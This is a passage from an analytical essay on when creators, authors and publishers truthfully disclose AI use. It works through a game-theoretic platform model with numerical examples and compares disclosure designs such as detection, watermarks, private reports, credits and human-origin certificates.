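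Kaplow and Shavell also consider why some people wouldn't report. The reduction for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk of getting caught or don't realise that what they did counts, like the freelancers who thought brainstorming with AI was too minor to mention. Others know they are unlikely to get caught. A creator whose image generator leaves no mark faces a much lower risk than the platform's average.

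### Adding the choice not to use AI

A creator can also avoid the problem by working without AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, include that choice in a model of a platform such as YouTube. The platform decides whether to require disclosure and how severely to punish concealment. Creators then choose how to make their work and whether to disclose their method, and viewers respond to what they see.

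The platform and the creator share the revenue from viewers' engagement. In the model, a human-made work earns 1 before the split, and all other amounts are relative to that.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Quality of AI-made work, where human-made work is 1 | 1, then 2 |
| *f* | Audience acceptance, the share of its value that AI-made work keeps once it has a label | Differs between creators, from 0 to 1 |
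| *b* | Chance that the platform's detector judges a work correctly | 0.6 |
| *k* | Share of the labelled value that is left when viewers learn that the creator hid the AI use | 0.8 |
| *p* | Sanction for concealment | Varies |
| *r* | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| *c* | Cost of making a work without AI | 0.5 |
| *d* | Cost with AI, as a share of *c* | 0.5 |

Creators differ only in acceptance, *f*. A poet's readers might abandon a poem with an AI label, giving the poet an *f* near 0, while viewers of a spreadsheet tutorial might hardly care. Wu and colleagues assume that every value between 0 and 1 is equally common, so 30 per cent of creators have an *f* below 0.3.

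Each creator picks whichever option pays most:

- No AI: 1 − *r* − *c*
- AI, concealed: (1 − *r*)[*b*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*v*] − *dc*
- AI, disclosed: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *dc*

A creator who works without AI keeps 1 − *r* of the revenue and pays the full production cost. One who discloses AI use pays less to make the work, but the work keeps only the fraction *f* of its value. The expected payoff from concealing AI use averages two outcomes. With probability *b*, the detector catches the creator, the work loses value both for being AI-made and for the deception, and the platform imposes the sanction. Otherwise, the work earns its full value *v*.

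To compare concealment with disclosure, set those two payoffs against each other. The production cost and the commission cancel out, because they are the same either way. The creator discloses if

(1 − *f*)*v* ≤ *b*[(1 − *fk*)*v* + *p*]

This is the simple honesty condition again. The left side is what the creator loses by disclosing. The right side is the chance of getting caught times the total loss if caught. Solving for *f* gives the acceptance above which a creator prefers disclosure to concealment:

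*f* = [(1 − *b*)*v* − *bp*] / [(1 − *bk*)*v*]

Setting the payoff from concealment equal to the payoff from working without AI gives another cutoff, above which concealment beats human work:

*f* = [(1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *b*)*v* + *bp*) − *c*(1 − *d*)] / [(1 − *r*)*bkv*]

If nobody wants to conceal, only the boundary between human work and disclosed AI matters. It lies at

*f* = [1 − *r* − *c*(1 − *d*)] / [(1 − *r*)*v*]

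### One example at two levels of AI quality

Suppose AI-made work is as good as human work (*v* = 1), and the platform requires disclosure but doesn't punish concealment. At acceptance *f*, a creator earns 0.2 without AI, 0.336*f* + 0.03 by concealing AI use and 0.7*f* − 0.25 by disclosing it. Concealing AI use earns more than working without AI once *f* exceeds 0.506, and disclosing it earns more than concealing it once *f* exceeds 0.769. About 51 per cent of creators therefore use no AI, 26 per cent conceal it and 23 per cent disclose it.

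Creators whose audiences are moderately accepting of AI are the ones who hide using it. Those with very sceptical audiences would lose so much if caught that they prefer to do the work themselves, and those with tolerant audiences lose little by being open. A creator whose audience has an acceptance of 0.7 loses 0.30 by disclosing. They would lose 0.44 if caught hiding it, but that happens only 60 per cent of the time, so the expected loss from hiding AI use is 0.264, slightly less than the loss from disclosing it.

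A sanction *p* of 0.06 is enough to make that creator disclose, and about 0.11 ends concealment altogether. At 0.11, a creator loses 11 per cent of the revenue they would receive for a human-made work.

But once the sanction reaches 0.11, slightly more than half of the former concealers give up AI rather than admit to using it. The share of creators who use no AI rises from 51 to 64 per cent, and the share who disclose rises from 23 to 36 per cent.

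If AI work is twice as valuable as human work (*v* = 2) and there is no sanction, 77 per cent of creators conceal their AI use, 23 per cent disclose it and nobody works without AI. The share who disclose is the same as before because *v* cancels out of the cutoff between concealment and disclosure when *p* is zero. The increase in concealment comes from people who would have worked without AI but now use it secretly. Ending concealment at this value of *v* requires a sanction of about 0.78.

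| AI quality and rule | No AI | AI, not disclosed | AI, disclosed | Platform earns | Creators earn on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1, no disclosure rule | 40% | 60% | – | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| *v* = 1, rule without sanction | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0.269 | 0.251 |
| *v* = 1, sanction of 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.281 | 0.245 |
| *v* = 2, no disclosure rule | 0% | 100% | – | 0.420 | 0.730 |
| *v* = 2, rule without sanction | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0.392 | 0.665 |
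| *v* = 2, sanction of 0.78 | 32% | 0% | 68% | 0.365 | 0.522 |

In the rows without a rule, the platform still labels the AI work its detector finds, but it doesn't penalize the creator, and viewers don't hold the creator's silence against them.

### How likely exposure is, and how much it hurts

The example depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. With *v* = 1 and no sanction, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 ends concealment. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded marked test files, platforms labelled 61 per cent of them, which is close to the 0.6 in the example. But only 33 per cent of the deepfakes in the researchers' sample of real posts on sensitive subjects had a platform label.

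Wu and colleagues consider only detectors that are right more than half the time. Their payoff formulas also apply to an AI user who faces a weaker detector. At a detection rate of 0.33, 91 per cent of creators would conceal their AI use and 9 per cent would disclose it, even though AI work is no better than human work. The sanction needed to stop them would be about 0.60, more than five times as high as before.

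The other important number is *k*, the damage from the deception itself. Experiments support the idea that exposure hurts more than disclosure. For example, people who learned late about the CDC's AI use trusted the agency less than those who had known from the start. But the experiments don't show how much engagement a creator would lose if exposed. In the example, a caught creator keeps 80 per cent of what the labelled work would otherwise have earned. If that fell to about 63 per cent, nobody would conceal AI use at *v* = 1, even without a sanction.

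But viewers can punish concealment only if they know about it. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) describes a single label format for all realistic AI videos, and the platform adds that label itself when a creator says nothing and its systems detect significant AI use. A viewer probably can't tell whether the creator disclosed the AI use or was caught. In that case *k* is 1, because being caught hurts a creator no more than disclosing would have. Concealment also leaves some chance of avoiding the label, so without a sanction no creator would have a reason to disclose.

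According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators who consistently fail to disclose may have their content removed or lose their place in the programme that lets them earn money from videos. A first lapse will probably lead only to the label. A creator who expects to get caught once therefore risks little, while one who posts every day and has built a business on the site risks much more.

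### Why the platform may not want the truth

In this model, the platform earns only a share of engagement, so it doesn't benefit when AI makes production cheaper. Creators keep all the savings and may therefore use AI even where it reduces engagement. A disclosure rule can help the platform by discouraging that use.

This is why the platform gains from honesty when *v* = 1. Without a rule, 60 per cent of creators use AI, and many of them have audiences who lose interest when the platform's label appears. With a sanction of 0.11, some of these creators return to human work, which keeps its full value, and the platform's earnings rise from 0.268 to 0.281.

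When *v* = 2, the platform wants the opposite, because hidden AI work earns it a great deal and every label reduces those earnings. A sanction high enough to end concealment leaves the platform with 0.365, 7 per cent less than it would earn from an unenforced rule and 13 per cent less than with no rule.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform will choose a disclosure rule only when AI quality and the cost saving are both intermediate. With the example's values, their formulas give a quality range of about 0.64 to 1.36. No creator would use AI below 0.64, so a rule would have no effect. The platform would prefer no rule above 1.36.

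The cost saving matters for a similar reason. If AI work is slightly better than human work (for example, *v* = 1.2), a rule benefits the platform only when AI cuts production costs by between 28 and 91 per cent. With a smaller saving, few creators use AI unless their audiences accept it, so the platform gains little from discouraging its use. With a larger saving, the penalty needed to deter creators loses the platform more engagement than it protects.

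The best sanction for the platform also changes as AI improves. In the example it goes through several stages:

- Up to a quality of about 0.84, nobody would conceal AI use, so no sanction is necessary.
- From 0.84 to 1.30, the best sanction is just high enough to stop concealment, and it rises from zero to 0.31.
- From 1.30 to 1.88, it stays at 0.31 and some creators conceal their AI use.
- Above 1.88, it drops to zero.

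A platform free to choose would abandon the rule at 1.36, early in the third stage. The later stages therefore describe a platform that must by law have a disclosure rule but sets its own penalties. It would comply by keeping the rule and punishing nobody.

The sanction of 0.31 comes from the formula *c*(1 − *d*)(1 − *bk*) / [*b*(1 − *r*)], which is proportional to the amount that AI saves the creator. If AI saved nothing, the sanction would be zero, even if creators still hid their AI use. The platform uses it to correct for creators' interest in cheap production, and any truthful reporting is a side effect.

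Investing in better detection can also reduce a platform's earnings when viewers like AI work as long as they don't know what it is. At *v* = 2, if the platform chooses its best sanction in each case, raising the detector's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the share of creators who conceal their AI use from 77 to 9 per cent, and the platform's earnings would fall from 0.392 to 0.366.

This gives a rule-maker a reason not to leave the sanction to the platform, but it doesn't prove that platforms are deliberately lax. Platforms may also care about regulators, advertisers and their long-term reputation, and the model includes none of these.

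### What creators lose

Creators as a group lose from the rule whenever it changes their behaviour. No individual creator gains either, because each way of using AI earns the same or less under the rule and human work earns the same. At *v* = 1, creators' average earnings fall from 0.274 without a rule to 0.245 with a sanction of 0.11. Creators lose 0.030, while the platform gains only 0.013.

The rule reduces AI use, so it raises the average quality of what creators publish when AI work is worse than human work (*v* below 1) and lowers it when AI work is better (*v* above 1). Once AI is so good that everyone uses it with or without the rule, the rule has no effect on quality.

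These calculations leave out the viewers' interest in the truth. Wu and colleagues count an undetected AI song at its full value *v*, even for a listener who wanted to support human musicians and so didn't get what she wanted. They do measure transparency, defined as one minus the share of works that are AI-made and unlabeled, and find that the rule always increases it, but they don't give it a monetary value. Their results therefore predict what platforms will choose, but can't settle whether society should have a disclosure rule.

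### If appeals cost something

The detector is equally accurate for AI and human work, so it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the human work in the example. Wu and colleagues assume that every wrongly flagged creator appeals successfully and at no cost.

Appealing an AI flag takes effort in practice. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music, which distributes music to streaming services, tells musicians who want to challenge a flag to send evidence such as a long history on social media, live footage, session files, raw demos or recordings of themselves at work. It promises a review within seven days, but some services may reject the song in the meantime. An established band can probably supply this evidence, but a teenager who records alone and deletes old files may not have much to send.

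Costly appeals make human work less attractive. Suppose an appeal costs 0.05, a tenth of the cost of making a work by hand, and 40 per cent of human creators need one. With *v* = 1 and no sanction, the share who use no AI falls from 51 to 45 per cent, and the share who conceal AI use rises from 26 to 32 per cent. The sanction needed to end concealment rises from 0.11 to 0.13.

The problem is worse if appeals fail. Kaplow and Shavell show that, when inspectors make mistakes, a sanction's deterrent effect depends on the gap between an offender's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. If every wrong flag stood, concealers in the example would have a 60 per cent chance of being punished and human creators a 40 per cent chance. Working without AI would then reduce a creator's expected punishment by only a fifth of the sanction. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the standard view in the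 economics of law that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does.

False flags don't weaken the reason to report in the same way. Someone who has already used AI weighs what they would lose by disclosing against their own chance of getting caught, and false flags on other people's work don't affect either. False flags mainly push creators towards using AI, since working without it no longer protects them from being flagged.

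Easy appeals also help creators who hide their AI use. YouTube lets creators remove most automatic labels, which is close to the free appeal in the model, but those who did use AI can remove them too, so their real chance of getting caught is lower than the detector's accuracy suggests.

### If viewers are suspicious of silence

Wu and colleagues assume that viewers take unlabelled work at face value. This can't hold for long at *v* = 2 with no sanction, because every creator in that example uses AI, so all unlabelled work is AI-made. Viewers who worked this out would discount unlabelled work as much as labelled work, and hiding AI use would bring no benefit.

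The 77 per cent figure is therefore too high for an audience that learns. Full honesty wouldn't last without a penalty either, because viewers would start to trust unlabelled work again and creators would gain by hiding their AI use. The outcome would lie somewhere in between.

Suspicion reduces the reward for hiding AI use at any given level of concealment, so it encourages disclosure and lowers the sanction needed. It also falls on people who used no AI. A rule that made people believe creators who disclose no AI use would help them, and they could gain more in trust than AI users lose. The result that creators as a group always lose might therefore not hold.

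The model's estimate of the temptation to hide AI use needs the least correction where labelling is already common. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. On the art platform that Du and colleagues studied, evasion rose again after automatic labelling. In a well-labelled feed, viewers may behave much as the model assumes, and its estimate would be close to correct.

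In *When capability hurts* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues model two creators of unequal talent who compete on price for an audience in which some viewers can recognise AI work without a label. When AI isn't very capable, a moderate increase in the number of these viewers makes the weaker creator more likely to disclose AI use. If they make up a large part of the market, the weaker creator uses AI less. Wang and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure may backfire where people strongly dislike AI, because it discourages creators from using it. Less AI use is a loss if AI would have improved the work, but audiences who want human work may see it as a success.

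### If acceptance of AI changes

Each creator's acceptance is fixed in the model, and the average is 0.5. A label therefore cuts the value of AI-made work by half on average, which is probably too pessimistic. Ratings of creative writing fell by 6.2 per cent in the experiments by Raj and colleagues. Funding on Kickstarter fell by about 40 per cent, but some of that probably had other causes.

If ratings translated directly into engagement, a creator facing a 6.2 per cent loss from disclosure should disclose whenever the chance of getting caught exceeds about 25 per cent, with *k* at 0.8 and no sanction. For a creator facing a 40 per cent loss, the threshold rises to about 77 per cent. When the loss is small, a mediocre detector may therefore be enough to make disclosure the best choice. People who would lose little often stay silent anyway, which suggests that many of them expect not to get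 caught or have never had to say whether they used AI.

As people get used to AI, a moderate rise in acceptance might increase concealment as well as disclosure. Suppose that creators were spread evenly across acceptance levels from 0.5 to 1. With *v* = 1 and no sanction, the share who disclose would double to 46 per cent, but the share who conceal would also double, to 53 per cent. Almost everyone would use AI, and many audiences would still dislike it enough to make hiding it worthwhile. Without a sanction, disclosing would be the best choice only where acceptance exceeded 0.77.

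Disclosure may change how people feel about AI use. If people see respected creators openly using AI, they may mind it less, which would make disclosure less risky for the next creator. But if most labels appear on careless work, viewers may come to expect labeled work to be careless, and careful creators will have more reason to hide their AI use.

Creators can also influence how their audience reacts. If specific wording helps as much as the Kickstarter studies suggest, an illustrator who can say exactly which parts AI made may lose less by disclosing than one who can only tick a box marked "AI-generated".

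## Disclosure designs that reward truthful reports

A maker who weighs only the consequences tells the truth when the loss from disclosing is no greater than the chance of getting caught times the loss if caught. A rule-maker can raise the chance of getting caught or the loss if caught, reduce the loss from disclosing, or reduce the gain from staying silent. Each of the seven designs below does at least one of these, but none serves every audience.

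### More detection and larger sanctions

The most direct approach is to catch more concealment and punish it more severely. This mainly serves intermediaries, which run the detectors and impose the sanctions. Readers benefit only if intermediaries share their findings with them.

Publishers already impose heavy sanctions. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news post by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) reports that Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March after similar allegations, which its author, Mia Ballard, denies. Losing a book deal is a strong deterrent, but it is fair only if the accusation is true.

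Suppose a platform checks 1,000 unlabelled works, 100 of which are AI-made. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the AI works and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It therefore flags 80 AI works and 45 human ones, so 36 per cent of the accused makers are innocent. Doubling the penalty would deter more concealment, but it would also double the harm to the 45 innocent makers.

For plain text, detectors now do much better than this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. At those rates, the platform would catch 97 of its 100 concealers and probably accuse nobody else.

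The models did worse on recent news, flagging 0.5 to 5 per cent of articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had judged to be human-written. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, so 5 per cent is now a pessimistic estimate of the error rate for text.

These results are for text that nobody had tried to disguise. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 academic abstracts, then ran the rewrites through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to evade detectors. Two commercial detectors flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the humanised abstracts.

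This difference greatly changes how large the sanction must be. A writer who would lose $300 by disclosing will disclose if she has a 97 per cent chance of getting caught and would lose more than about $309 in total if caught. If the chance is 4 per cent, the total has to exceed $7,500. Karr and colleagues tested one humaniser against an older version of Pangram, so the gap in detection rates may have narrowed since.

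They also found that, before any humanising, the detectors flagged between 38 and 80 per cent of abstracts that AI had only reworded. Such rewording is a rough stand-in for the help with wording that many universities allow, so a student who openly uses AI to polish her own essay may be more likely to be flagged than one who generates an essay and disguises it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked for better prose, not just corrected grammar, and some universities would forbid help of that kind.

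Disclosing in advance gives the first student some protection. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors disclose before anyone accuses them, so a disclosure can serve as evidence of how much AI they used. A platform can build on this by treating a flag as a reason to ask for drafts and by sanctioning only people whose accounts turn out to be false.

### Marks that the tool adds

When an AI tool marks its own output, the person using it no longer decides whether to disclose the AI use and can conceal it only by removing the mark or hoping that nobody reads it. Marks therefore make concealment more likely to be detected. They serve platforms, fact-checkers and regulators, which have the software to read them.

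The chance that an AI-made picture gets a label depends on both the tools and the platforms. Suppose 80 per cent of AI-made pictures come from tools that add marks, and platforms turn 61 per cent of the marks into labels, as they did with the test files in the September 2026 audit. About 49 per cent of AI-made pictures would then get a label. If platforms read every mark, the figure would be 80 per cent. EU law does not require them to, so a duty on platforms is the obvious next step.

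Such averages overstate the risk to people who want to hide their AI use. A hobbyist who doesn't mind a label will keep using a tool that adds marks, but an illustrator who would lose half her clients has a reason to find one that doesn't. The EU's marking duty applies to companies abroad if people use their output in the EU. However, the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use there should not by itself make the duty apply to a company that never offered its tool in the EU.

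The style of plain text often gives clues to which company's model generated it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, named the right company for 98 per cent of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the eight other developers, the models tested were right at most 35 per cent of the time. A regulator trying to trace a text to its tool would therefore succeed more often with the large American companies than with the other developers.

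Marks also leave the reward for silence in place, and may increase it as labels become more common.

### Private reports

A maker who doesn't want the public to know about AI use may still be willing to tell a company. Private reports serve the intermediary or regulator that receives them, and they encourage disclosure by reducing its drawbacks for the maker.

The *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, require users to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Text created by an AI tool counts as AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily. Authors who write the text themselves and use AI to brainstorm, refine it or check for errors don't have to report that use.

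Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived versions of the page and found that the rule has not changed since September 2023. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, had also asked Amazon to put disclosures on book listings, but Amazon had not agreed to this when it announced the rule, according to the Guild's *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*.

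Suppose a public AI label would cost a novelist 30 points of income. Hiding her AI use carries a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing 40 points, an expected loss of 8, so she will hide it. If she could instead report privately, with a 5 per cent chance of the report becoming public, her expected loss would be 1.5 points, so she would report.

Her decision depends on whether she trusts the platform. If she thought the report had more than about a 27 per cent chance of becoming public, she would expect to lose over 8 points by reporting and would go back to hiding her AI use. Amazon's guidelines don't promise to keep the answers private, and the Authors Guild said it hoped the rule would lead to public labels. A credible promise would be part of the contract, name who may see the report, and keep old reports private even if the platform later introduced public labels. Some risk would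 remain, because companies suffer leaks and courts can order them to hand over records.

Private reporting also needs some detection, because if concealers were never caught, even a 1.5-point loss would discourage disclosure. In this example, the platform has to catch about one concealer in 27, which is far easier than catching the three in four needed to make a public label worthwhile.

There is little evidence on whether authors are truthful with Amazon about using AI. Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text. Amazon can limit mass production without relying on authors' honesty. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that it now accepts only two new titles per format a week.

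Keeping AI use private leaves the public uninformed. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels sold on Amazon. In 20 per cent of them, it classified more than a quarter of the text as AI-written. None of the novels came with a statement to readers about whether it contained AI text. By the second quarter of 2026, the books with substantial AI text accounted for about a fifth of the sample's sales.

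Without labels, readers guess whether a book was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 per cent accused the book of being AI-written. Half of the critical reviews of one book made this accusation, but its average rating was still 4.1 stars, which would reassure a shopper who only glanced at the rating.

Amazon could publish totals, such as the share of new romance novels whose authors reported AI text, without revealing which authors reported it. Readers would then guess more accurately how likely a book is to contain AI text, but they still wouldn't know whether a particular book does.

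### Statements and credits that say what AI did

A more precise disclosure can also do the maker less harm. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who had used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout. The creator regarded these edits as minor and had not disclosed them, and also worried that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. A credit such as "AI extended the background" would correct that assumption.

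Credits serve end users who want more than a yes-or-no disclosure, and they give editors something to check. Fang and colleagues varied four facts in their survey, such as who led the work, and suggest that writers disclose all four.

In LeeYouk's prototype, creators choose from a list of techniques, state the purpose and outline the parts of the picture that AI changed, and viewers can blur those parts. It also shows each creator's past disclosures, so that openness might earn a good reputation over time. The 15 creators who tried it said it helped them explain their decisions. The study did not measure whether the prototype brought them more viewers or income.

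Evidence on the effect of detail is mixed. On Kickstarter, creators with specific disclosures raised more money than those with vague ones. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) describes an experiment with 34 news readers in which detailed disclosures lowered trust while one-line disclosures did not. The difference may come from what the details covered. A specific Kickstarter disclosure shows backers which parts of the product a person made. The detailed news disclosures added information about human oversight, responsible editors and how to report errors, which may have made readers wonder what could go wrong.

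Prajod's readers still wanted the information and suggested designs such as a bar showing how much of the work AI had done. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also cites an experiment in which listing an article's sources reduced the trust penalty for AI news.

Suppose the novelist loses 12 points for a precise credit, 30 for a bare "AI-generated" label, and 40 if she is caught concealing her AI use. The platform then has to catch more than 30 per cent of concealers to make the credit her best choice, compared with 75 per cent for the label.

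But an author who generated a whole book can write "AI helped with grammar" just as easily as one who only used it to fix commas. With credits, authors who would have said nothing may therefore understate their AI use instead. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) concerns a structured disclosure form for researchers. In its interviews, editors and reviewers described the current statements as an honour system, and one author planned to "keep it high level".

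Software may soon be able to check claims about whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas. Desai and colleagues tested models on this question. When AI had written or polished the prose but the ideas were a person's, the leading commercial models credited the ideas correctly in at least 96 per cent of cases. When a person had written up an AI's ideas, their accuracy ranged from 30 to 98 per cent.

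Castellacci and colleagues doubt that voluntary statements will ever become a workable standard, and they recommend a statement for each stage of the research. Readers who can't tell whether a voluntary statement is honest have little reason to reward honesty, so honest authors may stop disclosing. The paper also points out that many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI, so a reviewer who used it to check grammar can't disclose that without admitting a breach. People won't report AI use on a form unless the form has a category for permitted use.

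Some honest disclosures also reveal more than people intend. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that researchers who disclose AI translation may show reviewers that English isn't their first language, and that some reviewers may hold this against them.

### A named editor instead of a label

The EU's exception for text on matters of public interest lets publishers avoid the drawbacks of disclosing AI use. A publisher needs no AI label if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and a named person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Naming who is responsible helps regulators and anyone harmed by an error, because they know whom to pursue.

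The European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to review the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The public must also be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily.

In the Commission's examples, an AI-generated storm warning needs no label if an official approves it and the agency takes responsibility. AI-generated articles that another AI system edits need a label if the human editor only glances at the grammar. An AI-generated, self-published book on climate change also needs one if nobody competent has reviewed it, but the rule doesn't cover a fantasy novel. An author who privately reports both books to Amazon may therefore have to put a public label on the climate book for European readers,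 but not on the novel.

A careful editor is probably more useful than a label to a reader who wants accurate news, but the exception does not help a reader who cares how the article was made. Of Prajod's 34 participants, 24 wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* cites a survey in which only 19 per cent of people were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30 per cent with news that mixed AI and human work.

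The exception also creates a new temptation to lie. Suppose a news site would lose 30 points from a label, 10 from a proper review and 1 from a token review. If the authorities catch one token review in ten, the loss from being caught must exceed 90 points for the proper review to be the better choice. The lie is now about the review rather than the use of AI, but the same condition for honesty applies. Regulators can make claims of review easier to verify by asking for evidence, such as a record of who checked which facts and what they changed.

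### Labels only where content could mislead

A rule could require labels only on work that might deceive people, such as a realistic video of an event that never happened. The EU's deepfake disclosure requirement and several platforms' rules for realistic content are versions of this. Such a rule serves end users who want protection from deception, without requiring labels from makers of cartoons, fantasy novels and obvious jokes.

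Fewer labels may also reduce fatigue and allow more careful checking. Suppose only 200 of the platform's 1,000 unlabelled works are realistic, and 20 of those are AI-made. The detector, which catches 80 per cent of AI works and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, would flag 16 AI works and 9 human ones. Human works would still make up 36 per cent of those flagged, but a moderator can examine 25 cases much more thoroughly than 125.

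The wording of a label affects who is willing to use it. Wittenberg and colleagues found that a warning works better against misleading posts than an AI label alone. But makers won't label their own posts "misleading", so the platform or a fact-checker has to apply the warning.

An honest maker could use a more neutral description. Journalists' codes of ethics already call for clear labels on illustrations and re-enactments. The label "reconstruction of the accident" gives viewers the information they need without implying wrongdoing, so a broadcaster has little to lose by using it.

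The main weakness is that somebody has to decide what might mislead, and people disagree about that. A label that appears only on suspicious content carries more stigma, because viewers will take it as a judgment against the content. Fakes without a label may also seem more credible, which is known as the implied truth effect. The design leaves out listeners who just want to know whether a person wrote a song.

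### Proof of human origin

Proof of human origin lets people who didn't use AI show that they didn't, and makes it harder for AI users to pass as one of them. It serves audiences who value human work and the people who make it. The other designs try to persuade AI users to disclose their use.

In January 2025, the Authors Guild began certifying books as "Human Authored". Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) describes how an author or publisher registers a book in a public database and receives an official mark. Some of Prajod's readers also suggested a "No AI used" label for news.

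Certificates for human-made work can restore much of the old argument that AI users should gain nothing by staying silent. In the earlier example of 1,000 illustrations, half of them AI-made, known AI work loses 30 points and, when nobody labels, every illustration loses 15. If 80 per cent of the human illustrators obtain a certificate, 600 illustrations remain without one, and 500 of those are AI-made. Buyers then mark down each uncertified illustration by 25 points, so an AI user who stays silent loses only 5 points fewer than one who discloses, instead of 15 fewer.

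With certificates, the platform needs to catch fewer of the people who don't disclose their AI use. If the penalty for getting caught is 40 points, it has to catch 33 per cent of them to make disclosure worthwhile, compared with 60 per cent without certificates.

The scheme hurts human illustrators who have no certificate. Each of the 100 in this example loses 25 points instead of 15. They might be unable to afford the fee, have thrown away their sketches or have never heard of the scheme. It could do real harm to beginners, even if the certificate is cheap for established studios.

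A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. A certifier that relied on the detectors in Karr and colleagues' experiment would pass almost any humanised text. Drafts, sketches and recordings of the work are better evidence, but a certifier could examine them for only a small share of titles. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the number of self-published titles registered in the United States passed 3.5 million in 2025. The certifier would therefore have to check a random sample and withdraw the certificate from anyone it caught lying.

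People also disagree about what "human" means. LeeYouk's interviewees worried about unclear categories and about makers claiming the credit strategically. A certifier has to decide, for example, whether a novelist who asked a chatbot for plot ideas still qualifies. A narrow claim, such as "a person wrote every sentence", is easier to defend.

### What each audience gets

| Design | End users | Intermediaries | Regulators |
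|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and sanctions | Only what the platform chooses to show | Strong evidence on undisguised text, weak evidence on disguised text | Leads to follow up, but not proof |
| Marks added by the tool | Little, unless the platform turns marks into labels | A reliable signal when the mark survives | Often the tool, rarely the person |
| Private reports | Published totals at most | Detailed information that is hard to verify | Records for a particular case, if the law gives access |
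| Statements and credits | What AI did, for those who read them | A claim to check against drafts | A written statement that may prove false |
| Named editor | Somebody to complain to, but no information about AI | A duty to organise real reviews | A responsible person and a record of the review |
| Labels on misleading content | A warning about deception, but nothing about other AI work | The job of deciding what misleads | A narrower set of cases to enforce |
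| Proof of human origin | A way to choose human work | A way to offer a human-made category | A specific claim to test for fraud |

### A combined scheme and its weak points

An online bookshop could combine several of these designs. Every author would use fixed categories to report privately what AI did, and the contract would limit who could see the answer. Authors who used no AI could apply for a public certificate. Factual books would need a visible AI label unless a named person had reviewed them. The shop would check the reports with detectors and random requests for drafts, and punish false reports but not AI use. A regulator could inspect the records when investigating a complaint.

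The first problem is that authors can disguise AI text. With the novelist's numbers, she loses 1.5 points by reporting privately. If she runs her book through a humaniser and has a 4 per cent chance of getting caught, her expected loss from hiding is 1.6 points, so she has almost no reason to report. Random checks would give her more reason. If the shop asked one author in ten for drafts and caught half of those who were hiding AI use, her chance of getting caught would rise to about 9 per cent and her expected loss to 3.5 points.

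Certificates would strengthen her reason to report. Once most human authors had one, readers would already mark her uncertified book down by 25 points. A leaked report would lower it by only another 5, so her expected loss from reporting would be 0.25 points. Getting caught hiding her AI use would lower it by another 15, an expected loss of 0.6 points even at a 4 per cent chance of being caught. She would then expect to lose more than twice as much by hiding as by reporting, whereas without certificates the two losses are almost equal.

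The shop may be the weakest part of the scheme because it earns money from AI-written books and has little reason to look hard for false reports. An outside auditor could test a random sample of books each year and publish the share of false reports. The auditor would need the same access to drafts as the shop, so authors would have to trust one more party with their secrets.

The scheme would do little about deliberate fraud. Somebody selling a fake medical guide under an invented doctor's name won't report truthfully, and the shop would still have to find and remove the book. Readers who care about human authorship could buy certified books, but they couldn't tell whether an uncertified novel came from a chatbot or a beginner with no drafts to show.

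The shop would also be tempted to use the reports against the people who made them, for example by ranking AI-written books lower. It could impose some penalty without making lying the better choice. If the novelist has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, she loses 8 points by hiding her AI use and 1.5 by reporting it, so the shop could take up to 6.5 more points for reporting before she would be better off lying. If she uses a humaniser and the shop relies on detectors and random checks, it could take only about 2.
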